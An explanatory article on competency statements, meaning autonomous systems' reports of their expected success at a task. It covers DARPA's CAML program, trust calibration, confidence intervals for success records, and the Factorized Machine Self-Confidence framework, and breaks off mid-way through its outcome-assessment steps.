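# Competency statements for autonomous systems: what they should say and how people interpret them

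## What is a competency statement, and why would an operator want one?

A competency statement is a report in which an autonomous system predicts how well it will do a task, and under what conditions, in terms its user can understand. Before take-off, for example, a search drone might report a 90 percent chance of covering its area within an hour in light wind, and a much lower chance in gusts. The phrase comes from the Competency-Aware Machine Learning program (CAML), which DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in 2019. The idea applies to robots, road vehicles, aircraft, and software agents that run on language models.

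The reader of such a report is the operator, the person, expert or not, who decides whether and how to use the system on a task. Operators need the report because people's usual way of judging ability works badly on machines. Someone who watches a new colleague reverse a van neatly into a loading bay can fairly assume that the colleague also knows to stop at a red light. In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (2023), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people intuitively infer wider competence from a single performance, but that this inference fails for AI programs, whose competence may be far narrower than any person's. He repeated a case in which ChatGPT, which could be funny on request, agreed that a smaller car might help with a table that did not fit in the car. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but Brooks's argument is mainly about how people judge machines.

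*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people guess where a language model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks from two standard test collections. People's guesses were consistent enough for a language-processing program to predict, but they matched the models' actual successes poorly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. The study covers text questions and models of its time, so it is only indirect evidence about how someone watching a drone would judge its abilities.

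A second difficulty is that autonomous systems generally cannot assess or communicate their own competence (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*). A drone's designers usually know what it can do, but its end users do not, as Ahmed pointed out in CU Boulder's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem*. *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator with little training who does not know how an aircraft behaves in bad weather.

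### The definition and its neighbours

Israelsen and colleagues define a competency statement as a report of how an agent's outcomes compare with a standard. The agent is the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions. It operates in a context *C*, which includes the hardware and the surroundings, and produces outcomes *O*. An evaluator, often the operator, sets a competency standard Σ, the level of performance that counts as good enough. An indicator function *I* then compares *O* with Σ in the context *C*.

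The running example is a truck that must carry doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Sensors along the roads give uncertain readings of where the gang is. A dispatcher, who doesn't know the software in detail, can let a run go ahead or call it off. Whether the truck is competent depends on the standard, which might be a delivery time, a rate of successful runs or an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts. A truck that gets through on 85 runs in 100 is competent if the bakery requires 80, but not if it requires 90.

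Whether the truck is competent depends just as much on its operating conditions, which are the features of the setting that affect performance, such as weather, terrain or the state of the sensors. Designers build an agent on assumptions, for instance that the road sensors work and the onboard processor stays cool. The truck should do about as well as its designers intended while these assumptions hold, but the chance of a competent run falls, often drastically, when one of them fails. A general statement such as "the truck can navigate city streets safely" is therefore little use to a dispatcher on a 38-degree day if the sensors' normal range ends at 30.

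An explanation is one of several familiar kinds of information that resemble a competency statement but serve a different purpose. It gives the reasons for a decision, such as why the truck turned left at a junction. Israelsen and colleagues object that methods for explaining decisions usually assume the agent can do the task, so they don't address whether anyone should have assigned it. For example, a truck could give clear reasons for every turn on a route it had little chance of finishing.

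A confidence score applies to a single output, so each score can be high even when the whole run has a much lower chance of success. The truck's camera software may label a shape as a motorcycle with a score of 0.98, but a run requires many such judgements, along with planning, fuel and a usable road. Suppose a run needs 20 correct judgements, each has a 98 percent chance of being right, errors are independent and any error ruins the run. The chance of success is then 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent.

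Developers also write documents that describe a system in general, whereas a competency statement is specific to the task and the moment. A model card describes what a machine-learning model is for and how it did in tests. A vehicle's declared operating domain lists the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed its automated driving. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which Brooks quotes at length, warned that the model tended to make up facts, and it restated a ban on using the model to offer legal or health advice. Such a warning applies equally to every user and every question, so a user can't learn from it how likely the model is to get the present question right. Similarly, a driver can't learn from an operating domain that includes rain how the car will cope with tonight's rain and a dirty camera.

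### Before, during and after a task

A competency statement made before a task helps the operator decide whether to assign it. A dispatcher, for example, can send a truck, delay it or cancel the run. Jiangying Zhou, the DARPA manager who launched the program, listed the operator's questions in DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019): under what conditions to let the machine do its job, under what conditions to supervise it, and which machine or combination of machines to choose (her example was a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night). The decision depends on the alternatives as well as on how well the machine is expected to perform. Eric Frew, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked in CU Boulder's article whether a person should trust a drone to deliver medicine or take it by car, which would take three times as long.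 Moderate doubt about the drone is enough reason to choose the car if the patient can wait, but may not be if the patient can't.

Once the task is under way, the operator has to decide whether to let the system carry on, take over or stop it. If a road closes or the light fades, the forecast made at the depot no longer applies. The system could recompute its forecast continuously, but that takes computing time that a moving robot may not have. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses a fast statistical test to compare the robot's observations with its model's predictions and decide when a new assessment is needed. Such a robot would alert its operator when something had changed.

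After a task, the operator knows the outcome and has to decide what to do before the next one. In the delivery example, the dispatcher uses an assessment after the run to decide whether the truck needs new software or hardware. The outcome alone is a weak guide, since a truck may arrive on time only because the gang happened to be elsewhere. A useful statement would help the dispatcher tell whether the truck performed well or was just lucky.

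### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Research on competency statements distinguishes a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. To see the differences, suppose a car has a parking assistant, and before each attempt the screen shows the assistant's chance of parking without a scrape.

Trust is the driver's willingness to depend on the assistant. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, describe it as a psychological state in which someone considers another party's characteristics and then willingly depends on that party or becomes vulnerable to it. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the driver does, whether she presses the button and looks away, keeps a foot over the brake while the car steers, or parks by hand.

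Trust and reliance often move together, but they need not. Williams, Yuh and Jain, in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, point out that the decision to rely on a system depends on trust in the system and also on people's confidence in their own skill. A driver who parks well may trust the assistant and never use it, while a nervous one may press the button with little trust at all. For this reason Conlon and colleagues measured trust and reliance separately in an experiment with a simulated robot that participants could drive themselves or leave to drive on its own. They gave participants a trust questionnaire, and they also counted moves:

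control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The result ranges from −1, when the participant does all the driving, to +1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant makes 10, the result is 0.5. In *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), an early version of their survey of the field, Israelsen and Ahmed held that such behavior is the most appropriate measure unless the system's purpose is to change the trust people report.

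Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The driver's trust is calibrated if she trusts the assistant in wide bays by daylight, where it succeeds, and distrusts it in tight bays on a slope, where it fails. Too much trust can lead to a scraped door, while too little means she doesn't use a feature she paid for. More trust is not always better, so a good statement should lower the driver's trust when the assistant is unlikely to succeed in the bay ahead.

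Forecasts are calibrated when the probabilities on the screen match how often the attempts succeed. For example, of all the attempts for which the screen showed 80 percent, about 80 percent succeed. An engineer can check this from a log of forecasts and outcomes without studying drivers. This is an important difference from calibrated trust, which exists only in a person.

An accurate forecast doesn't ensure that the driver knows when to rely on the parking assistant, and a driver can know this without one. The screen may correctly show an 80 percent chance of success, and the driver may take it as a promise and break a wing mirror. Or the screen may wrongly show 99 percent every time, while a driver who has owned the car for a year ignores it and knows which bays the assistant can't handle. Even a calibrated forecast may not help the driver decide when to use the assistant. Suppose the assistant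 succeeds in 95 percent of wide bays and 45 percent of tight ones, and the driver meets both equally often. A screen that always showed 70 percent would be calibrated, since 70 percent of attempts would succeed, but it wouldn't help the driver tell which bays to park in by hand.

Lee and See's research review *Trust in automation* describes trust as forming through analytic, analogical and affective processes, or roughly, reasoning, comparison and feeling. A competency statement mainly supplies material for reasoning, but some operators may give more weight to a smooth ride or to a likeness to some other machine that worked well.

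### From self-confidence to the DARPA program

Engineers were working on machine self-confidence well before 2019. Around 2010, Roehr and Shi proposed that a robot in a team of humans and robots use a measure of self-confidence to control its own level of autonomy, in *Using a self confidence measure for a system initiated switch*. In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes published work on competency boundaries, the limits beyond which a system can no longer do its task well. According to Conlon and colleagues, Hutchins and colleagues treated self-confidence as the agent's belief in its ability to meet mission goals, modelled it through the stages of sensing, optimization and verification, and action, and designed the Trust Annunciator Panel to display it to an operator.

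In that scheme, experts had to assign the displayed self-confidence values in advance for every scenario the system might meet, as *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) notes. The work grows quickly, since ten conditions with three levels each make 59,049 combinations. An alternative was to compute the value. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), by Israelsen and Ahmed, reports Aitken's proposal for a self-confidence value from −1 (a complete lack of confidence in achieving the mission) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 for total uncertainty. At the time, researchers had worked out only two of its five component measures quantitatively. By 2015 there was enough interest in the subject for an AAAI symposium, *No. 5: Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, with papers on topics ranging from adaptive flight control to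 robots that pick parts from bins.

DARPA's program took up the same problem for machine learning, where behavior comes from training and even the designers may not know its limits. The program's goals, as set out in DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, fell into four technical areas:

- **Memory of experiences.** The system records the conditions that it meets in operation. Users specify some of these in advance and the system discovers others.
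- **Task strategies.** The system analyzes its own behavior, summarizes it into general patterns and identifies what controls them. DARPA's example for a self-driving car was the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."
- **Competency statements.** The system combines its experiences and strategies to determine its competence at a given task, and describes its strategy and expected performance in a form that people can understand.
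- **Demonstrations.** Teams try the finished systems on military platforms.

The solicitation, quoted in Intelligence Community News's *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, excluded solutions handcrafted for particular applications, which would probably have ruled out values assigned by experts. Under it, DARPA would evaluate how accurately the machine communicated its competence, but not how people perceived that competence. A team could therefore pass with true statements that operators misread, or understood and then ignored. A statement's accuracy is a separate question from whether people understand it and whether they use the system better as a result.

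Military & Aerospace Electronics, in *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, reported four contracts in September and October 2019 totaling $20.9 million: $4.7 million for SRI International, $6 million for Raytheon BBN, $5.4 million for Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and $4.9 million for BAE Systems, which developed a system called MindfuL. The plan was three years of research and one year of demonstrations. Other groups also took part. CU Boulder announced a $3.9 million DARPA grant for a competency-aware machine learning project led by Draper Laboratory, with the University of Texas at Austin as another partner. The Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* lists a small award that ran from January 2021 to November 2022.

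Much less is public about how the program ended. Four years from the first contracts would have ended in autumn 2023. In March of that year, DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), from the Pentagon's test and evaluation office, still described the program's aims in the future tense. DARPA's *CAML*, the program's own page, now marks it as complete but gives no end date or results from the demonstrations.

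## What should a competency statement say?

A competency statement should give its reader enough to compare the system's likely results with what the job requires. The formal account by Israelsen and colleagues, which the journal *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* published in December 2025, is a good basis for working out what that involves. The comparison at its center can be written as

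*I*(*O* | *C*, *A*, Σ)

The indicator function *I* compares the outcomes *O* with the competency standard Σ, for an agent *A* working in a context *C*. The statement reports the result. A change in the agent, the context or the standard can change that result, so a reader who doesn't know all three can't tell what the result means.

### From the formula to the parts of a statement

The agent includes the shortcuts its software takes because it can't compute a perfect plan in time. The hardware is part of the context, not the agent, so the same program running in an old truck and a new one is the same agent in two contexts. Its success rate in the new truck may not hold in the old one.

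The context also includes conditions that affect the job but that the agent doesn't use in planning. In the doughnut truck example, the software plans with the positions of the truck and the motorcycle gang, but it may ignore temperature, humidity, traffic and the state of the onboard processor, all of which can spoil a run. A useful statement has to cover these conditions too, using information from other sources, such as a thermometer or a log of past runs.

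Outcomes can be any results that someone cares about, even the truck's courtesy to other road users. The evaluator doesn't have to be the dispatcher. Israelsen and colleagues also mention the bakery's owner, an engineer and a city official, and they allow for a monitoring program or the agent itself. Evaluators can have different standards, so a quick run may please the dispatcher but fail the city official's standard because the truck got two speeding tickets.

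The same truck on the same map sometimes gets through and sometimes meets the gang, so the formal account treats outcomes as random variables, which have a range of possible values and a probability for each. Comparing outcomes with a standard usually gives a chance of success or a margin above or below the standard, and rarely a plain yes or no.

These definitions imply that a competency statement should specify the task, what counts as success, the conditions and the expected performance. It should also give the evidence for the performance estimate, because the agent bases that estimate on its own model or past experience, and either can be misleading. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish what an agent achieves from how it achieves it, which is a reason to include the agent's strategy. The context can also change after the agent makes its forecast, so the statement should say which changes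 would invalidate it.

DARPA similarly listed what machine-learning systems could not communicate: their strategies, how complete their training was for a given task, the factors that might influence their actions, and their likelihood of success under specific conditions.

Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the difference conditions make with two statements about the truck. The general one is that the truck can safely navigate the city streets and carry heavy loads in hot, humid weather. The specific one, which applies to one software configuration and one road network, is that the truck can safely avoid the gang over a range of 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. A dispatcher can check tonight's job against each of these limits. She can see that a 250 kg load is over the limit, which she couldn't tell from the word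 "heavy".

Even the specific statement lacks several of the seven parts. "Can safely avoid" gives no probability, so a dispatcher may read it as a guarantee. The statement also leaves out how many runs support the claim, whether a truck that evades the gang but arrives three hours late has succeeded, and whether the truck avoids the gang by driving around it or by waiting for it to leave. Israelsen and colleagues offered the pair to illustrate operating limits, not as a template for designers.

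### The task and what counts as success

A true success rate can mislead if it describes only part of the job. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested several control programs on real robot arms. In one task, two arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake, lift it and put it on a plate. One program flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the whole task in only 4. "Flips pancakes with 100 percent success" would be true of this program, but a cook who took it to mean that the pancake would reach the plate would have been wrong in 19 of the 23 attempts.

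It is also hard to know when a job has become a different task. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a truck that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies just as well, because the cargo hardly changes the difficulty. A new instruction to save fuel, avoid potholes or never break the speed limit may change the difficulty a lot if the designers didn't plan for it. A dispatcher could easily see all of these as small variations on one job, so the statement should describe the task in enough detail for her to notice that she has added a constraint.

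People can watch the same run and disagree about whether it succeeded. Three researchers in Kress-Gazit and colleagues' group watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two judged the run a failure and the third a success. Suppose a log of 100 runs contains 70 clear successes, 10 clear failures and 20 runs like this one. The robot's success rate is 70 percent if the person keeping the log counts those 20 runs as failures, and 90 percent if they count them as successes.

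Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed criterion for success before the trials, for instance that the robot pours all the ice into the sink and puts the cup back without tipping it over. They recommend that the robot's designer write the criterion and someone else apply it, since a newcomer is more likely to have trouble with unclear wording. A competency statement needs a short version of the same criterion. If the operator's standard is stricter than the one used for the log, the logged success rate will be too high for her purposes.

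### Conditions, and what an average hides

Suppose a delivery drone succeeds on 98 percent of its trips in clear weather and 60 percent in rain, and that nine trips in ten take place in clear weather. Its overall success rate is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2 percent

The drone's 94 percent success rate is correct as an average for the year, but it misstates the chance of failure on every individual trip. An operator who reads it on a rainy evening will expect about 6 failures in 100 trips, when the right number is 40. On a clear day, it makes the drone look three times as likely to fail as it is.

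The average also depends on how people have used the drone. If half of next month's trips are in rain, the overall rate will fall to 79 percent even though the drone hasn't changed. Averages can also rank two drones in the wrong order. A rival drone that succeeded on 99 percent of clear trips and 70 percent of rainy ones would be better in both kinds of weather. But if its owner sent it out in rain half the time, its average would be about 85 percent, and an operator who compared averages would choose the worse drone.

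Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two T-shirt-folding programs on real robots, running each program five times from each of five starting arrangements. The programs had similar overall success rates, 72 and 80 percent. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who tried one program mainly on the easy arrangements and the other mainly on the hard ones could have concluded that one was far better. For an operator, knowing which arrangements to avoid is much more useful than knowing that a program succeeds 72 percent of the time.

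A competency statement can name conditions but not the right ones. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA's program asked its teams to specify four measures of how good an assessment was, two of which apply to conditions. Coverage is whether the assessment includes everything that influences competence, and correctness is whether it gets the effect of each influence right. A drone that reports on rain but not on wind has a coverage problem. If it expects rain to lower its performance by 5 percentage points when the actual drop is 38, it has a correctness problem. The other two measures were fidelity, which is how accurately the system predicts its level of competence, and reliability, which is whether it keeps to the level it has stated.

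### Expected performance

A single number for expected performance can hide how bad the failures are. A drone that fails on 6 trips in 100 may arrive ten minutes late on those trips, or it may drop the medicine in a river. Combining all the outcomes into one score doesn't solve this problem. In Israelsen and colleagues' framework, an outcome assessment is a score from −1 to 1 that reflects both how likely the agent is to beat the standard and by how much. They acknowledge that a moderately positive score can describe very different prospects. The agent may usually gain a little and very rarely lose a lot, or usually lose a little and very occasionally gain a lot.

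A bakery sending doughnuts might accept either prospect, but a hospital sending the only dose of a drug would want to know about the rare large loss, even if the average looks good. As one remedy, Israelsen and colleagues discuss calculating a separate score for each kind of outcome. A statement for operators could do this in plainer terms by giving both the chance of an on-time delivery and the chance of losing the cargo. It needs separate figures only for outcomes that the operator would treat differently.

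### The evidence: two cars at night in the rain

Jiangying Zhou gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. Each car reports how accurately it distinguishes people from objects in such conditions and how many times it has completed the task. Car A reports 90 percent accuracy and over 1,000 completions, while Car B reports 99 percent accuracy but fewer than 100 completions. DARPA called the example simplified and did not say which car the rider should take.

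Car A has more experience but car B has the better record, and the rider can use a confidence interval to weigh the two together. A 95 percent interval is a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the record. If people calculated such intervals for many records, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method sets the lower limit at the true rate that would produce a record this good or better only 2.5 percent of the time.

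The calculation is simple when there are no failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 10 successes in 10 trials is *p*¹⁰. Setting *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.69, so the interval runs from 69 to 100 percent. The table uses round numbers for the two cars and adds two shorter records for comparison. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the lower limit for 20 successes in 20 trials.

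| Record | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Car A, 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Car B, 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |

Car B still looks better, even with a tenth of car A's experience, because its whole interval is above car A's. A car with a true accuracy of 90 percent has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting at least 99 out of 100 right. But if car B's record were 10 out of 10, the rider couldn't tell whether it was better than car A or had been lucky, because a car that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of a perfect score over ten trials. Car B would need about 36 trials without an error to bring the lower limit of its interval above 90 percent.

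Other formulas give different limits. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists a Wilson lower limit of 72 percent for 10 successes in 10 trials. The simplest textbook approximation gives an interval of 100 to 100 percent for the same record, which would imply to the rider that ten successful trials prove the system never fails. *Physical AI* recommends the exact or Wilson method when rates are close to 0 or 100 percent.

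Records as short as ten trials are common in robotics. *RoboLab* (2026), a collection of simulated tasks for testing robot control programs, runs each program ten times per task. At a success rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* therefore treats its single-task figures as coarse indicators and recommends at least 100 runs for firmer conclusions, which cuts the margin to about 10 points. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes even more, about 356 trials of each system.

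Reporting results by condition makes the shortage worse, because each condition has fewer trials behind it. Suppose the delivery drone has made only 100 trips, 10 of them in rain, and 6 of those 10 succeeded. The Wilson interval for its success rate in rain is 31 to 83 percent. The operator now has a figure for the right weather, but the range is too wide to help much. A wider interval is safer, but *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) points out that a range of 0 to 100 percent, which is certain to contain the true rate, provides little insight.

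A designer therefore has to choose between a precise figure for mixed conditions and a less precise one for the conditions the operator faces. The less precise figure is usually better, provided that the statement includes the number of trials. The operator can then see that the drone has little experience of rain, whereas "94 percent" for mixed conditions gives her no reason to hesitate. Zhou described this kind of warning from a machine that could report doing well in some conditions and having little experience in others.

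### What the two-car example leaves out

The rider wants to arrive safely, which depends on much more than how accurately the car tells people from objects. That accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the car notices people. If one in every hundred things a car meets is a person, a car that labels everything an object is 99 percent accurate but misses every person. Accuracy also ignores how serious each mistake is. A car may brake unnecessarily if it mistakes a mailbox for a person, which is much less serious than failing to brake because it mistook a person for a mailbox.

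The count is also ambiguous, because "the task" that car A has completed more than 1,000 times could be one act of recognition or a whole drive. The intervals in the table are based on the first reading. If the task is a whole drive, each completion contains hundreds of recognitions, and the rider would need to know how many drives ended safely.

*CORE-RL* (2026) explains that the exact method for calculating the intervals also requires trials to be independent and come from the same distribution, so that one result doesn't affect the next and the chance of success stays the same. *CORE-RL* meets this requirement by resetting a simulator to a fresh random state before every run. A real car can't be reset this way, and if its 100 recognitions all come from one wet evening on one street, they share the same lighting, camera and perhaps the same few pedestrians.

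In such cases, 100 trials may contain much less information than 100 independent trials would. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes this point about robot hands. Support for a claim that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects depends on the number of different objects tested, not the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, if car B had encountered the same ten people and objects ten times each, its record might provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, and it would again be unclear which car to choose.

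Even a long record of independent trials shows only how a system performs in the conditions where it was tested. *Physical AI* warns that limits calculated from such a record don't establish how the system will do when conditions change. If all of car B's wet nights were in summer drizzle, its interval of 95 to 100 percent doesn't apply to a November storm. A statement should therefore give the number of trials, where and when they took place, and how similar their conditions were to tonight's.

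### Strategy, and what would make the statement void

A strategy is a short description of how the system will go about the task, such as DARPA's sample rule that a car drives slowly on dirt roads. A passenger who doesn't know the rule may think the car has a fault when it slows down on gravel, and may take the wheel when it was driving well. Israelsen and colleagues refer to a similar problem among airline pilots, called automation surprise, in which an aircraft responds to a command in a way that doesn't fit the pilot's understanding of the automation. They argue that supervisors naturally think about other agents in terms of what those agents perceive, want and can do. A strategy helps supervisors predict what the system will do, and it doesn't have to justify every turn.

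A description of the system's strategy also helps the operator judge whether it succeeds in an acceptable way. In some of Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, the truck's planner searched far enough ahead to detect the danger but not far enough to find a good way past it. The truck seems to have hung back to avoid capture and lost time. A dispatcher who didn't know that the truck avoided capture by waiting would mistake its low capture rate for competence.

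The last part of a statement lists the changes that would void it. These differ from the conditions, which describe the situation the forecast assumes. For instance, a forecast that assumes a light wind of 10 km/h may still be roughly right at 15 km/h, so the operator also needs to know the speed at which she should stop using it. Conlon and colleagues warn that in long or complex tasks, a forecast made beforehand can quickly become outdated, and an operator who still relies on it may unintentionally push the robot beyond its limits. This concern is reasonable, but they did not measure it, because their participants did short, simple tasks.

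Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured a case in which a performance record stopped applying. One of their shirt-folding programs succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the starting arrangements. After a reorganization of the lab, they ran the same program from the same arrangements and it failed 8 times out of 8. At the old success rate, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 4,400 tries. They suspected that something in the robot's surroundings had changed, and they could detect the effect only because they had kept a record of the arrangements. A competency statement would be unlikely to list a lab reorganization among the conditions that make it void.

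Any list of voiding conditions will be incomplete, so an operator shouldn't take it as a promise that nothing else can go wrong. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent may depend on a very large number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computing than running the agent itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. Some failures change the odds without deciding the outcome, as when a road sensor breaks down but so do the gang's motorcycles.

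### How much can an operator read?

A 120-word statement takes half a minute to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A dispatcher planning the evening's deliveries has time to read it. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 meters in half a minute, so a driver deciding whether to take over needs a statement of a few words at most.

Israelsen and colleagues give a reason to prefer short statements even when there is time for longer ones. They argue that people who supervise others don't usually examine all the assumptions behind a task before they delegate it. This suggests that a complete list of assumptions would mostly go unread. But their claim is an observation about how supervisors behave, not the result of an experiment comparing longer and shorter statements.

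Their own framework has five indicators, and they consider having the system report either all five or only the worst. The worst score is quick to read and errs on the side of caution, but the operator may also need to know what is wrong. In one of their simulations, the truck scored −1, the lowest possible, on a map where it could do much better, because the planner had not finished computing a good route. A dispatcher who saw only the −1 might cancel the delivery when the planner only needed more computing time. She would need a second score, for the quality of the plan, to see this.

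BAE Systems' MindfuL software has separate interfaces for two audiences, according to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*. The live interface gives statements about the current conditions, the strategy and the expected performance, and may recommend an action such as manual override. The other lets users review and label past experiences, which improves later statements.

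A recommended action is quicker to read than a forecast, but the right recommendation depends on information the system may not have. For example, manual override makes sense only if the person can do better than the machine, and a tired driver in heavy rain may not be able to. A recommendation may still be the best thing to display when the person has only seconds to respond. For planning, a forecast is safer because the operator can weigh it against her alternatives.

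The same reasoning helps in choosing which voiding conditions to state. A system can detect some changes itself, such as an overheating sensor, and withdraw its forecast when they occur, so the operator doesn't need to remember them. The statement can then be limited to changes the system can't detect, such as a box packed heavier than the order form shows. The information most likely to change the decision should come first, which is usually the chance of success in the present conditions, shown next to the standard. The rest can be available separately for operators who have time to read it or have doubts they want to check.

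### A weak statement rewritten

Suppose that the delivery drone from the earlier example has to take medicine to a clinic on a rainy evening, and that it reports: "This drone delivers medicine with 94 percent success in most weather." The dispatcher requires a 90 percent chance of success, so she would send it. A better statement would begin with one line:

"Rain tonight: about a 60 percent chance of delivery on time. You asked for 90."

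She now has good reason to send a car instead. If she wants to know more, she can open the rest, which uses invented figures to fill in all seven parts:

| Part | What the statement gives |
|---|---|
| Task | Carry one 2 kg box of medicine 12 km from the depot to the clinic, leaving at 8 pm. |
| Success | The box arrives undamaged within 30 minutes. |
| Conditions | Steady rain, with wind of about 10 km/h. |
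| Expected performance | 60 percent arrive on time, 38 percent arrive late or turn back, and 2 percent lose the box. |
| Evidence | 100 trips on this route in similar rain, of which 60 succeeded. The true rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. |
| Strategy | The drone flies low and slowly in rain, and turns back if it can't see the landing pad. |
| Void if | The wind passes 20 km/h, the box weighs more than 2 kg, or the clinic moves the landing pad. |

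## How can a system forecast its own success at a task?

A system can forecast its success by simulating the task many times and counting the successful runs. If a truck's software simulates tonight's delivery 1,000 times and the truck completes 850 of them, it can report an 85 percent chance of success. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how closely the simulation matches the real roads. The way designers summarize the runs also affects what the operator learns, because some summaries measure something other than the chance of success.

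### Rewards, policies and simulated runs

In a simple case from Conlon and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide to reach a goal. Driving into a crater ended the run. Debris pushed the robot onto a neighboring square at random, so the same route could succeed on one run and fail on the next.

The designers gave each event points, called a reward, so that the software could compare plans. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for every move. The software used these rewards to compute a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "on this square, go left". The best policy earns the most points on average.

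Engineers call a problem like this a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the rewards, and the probability that each action in a given situation leads to each next situation. To simulate a run, a program looks up the policy's action for the current square, draws the result at random using those probabilities, adds the points, and repeats until the run ends. A robot that reaches the goal after 40 moves finishes with 100 − 40 = 60 points, and one that falls into a crater after 20 moves finishes with −120. Conlon and colleagues' program simulated 100 runs for each layout of the grid.

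The software uses average points to choose its policy, but Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to simply report that average to the operator. An average doesn't show how widely the results vary or how bad the worst ones are. The points are also partly arbitrary, since doubling every reward would double the average but leave the best policy unchanged. An operator who reads that a run is worth 24 points on average therefore can't tell whether to allow it.

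### The five factors

Simulated runs can mislead for reasons that don't show up in the runs. For example, the planner may have had too little time, or the software may have misinterpreted the operator's instructions. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the framework that Israelsen and colleagues describe, therefore divides a system's self-assessment into five factors. The examples in the table are from their doughnut truck.

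| Factor | Question it answers | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right task? | The dispatcher has changed her preferences, and the software may have translated them badly. |
| Model and data validity | Does the software's model match the real world closely enough? | The model tracks the truck and the gang only coarsely. |
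| Solver quality | Is the method that computes the policy good enough for this task? | The planner has time to try only a few routes. |
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | The truck has less time, or must pass through a distant stop first. |
| Historical performance and experience | What do past runs of this task and similar ones suggest? | The truck has done badly on these roads before. |

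*Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, by McGinley and Ahmed, lists the same five factors under slightly different names. At that time, researchers had studied how to compute two of them, outcome assessment and solver quality. Israelsen and colleagues' later paper also gives detailed methods for only these two. Computing these two factors assumes the model of the task is sound and uses numbers that the software already produces. The other three factors concern the quality of the model itself, which is largely a product of the user's intentions and the designers' judgment.

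Model validity is the easiest of the three to check. An engineer can calculate how probable the records of past runs would be if the model were right. This requires records, so it isn't possible before a truck's first delivery on a new road network. Testing the fit of models without explicit probabilities, such as some neural networks and simulators, is still an open problem.

Alignment with user intent depends on whether the rewards rank results as the user would and whether the model includes everything that matters to the user. Methods that infer people's preferences from their behavior could help to check the rewards. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can check whether the model includes everything that matters. This is hard partly because an unlimited number of different models can describe the same task equally well, so there is no single correct model to compare against.

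Historical performance is hard to use because someone has to decide which experience counts. Suppose high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to give up chases early, or to wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. The truck's model includes neither tactic, but another company's trucks may already have faced both. Their experience is clearly relevant, but it's not obvious how much a run by a different truck with different cargo should change tonight's forecast.

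### Outcome assessment, step by step

Outcome assessment turns a set of simulated runs into one score and then into a label:

1. Simulate the task many times and record the total reward of each run.
2. Choose a threshold, the lowest total reward that counts as acceptable. This is the competency standard.
3. Find the average margin above the threshold, counting runs below it as zero. Find the average shortfall below the threshold in the same way.
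4. Divide the average margin by the average shortfall to get a ratio.
5. Convert the ratio to a score between −1 and 1.
6. Replace the score with a label for the operator.

In its standard form, Israelsen and colleagues' formula for the fifth step is

score = (ratio − 1) / (ratio + 1)

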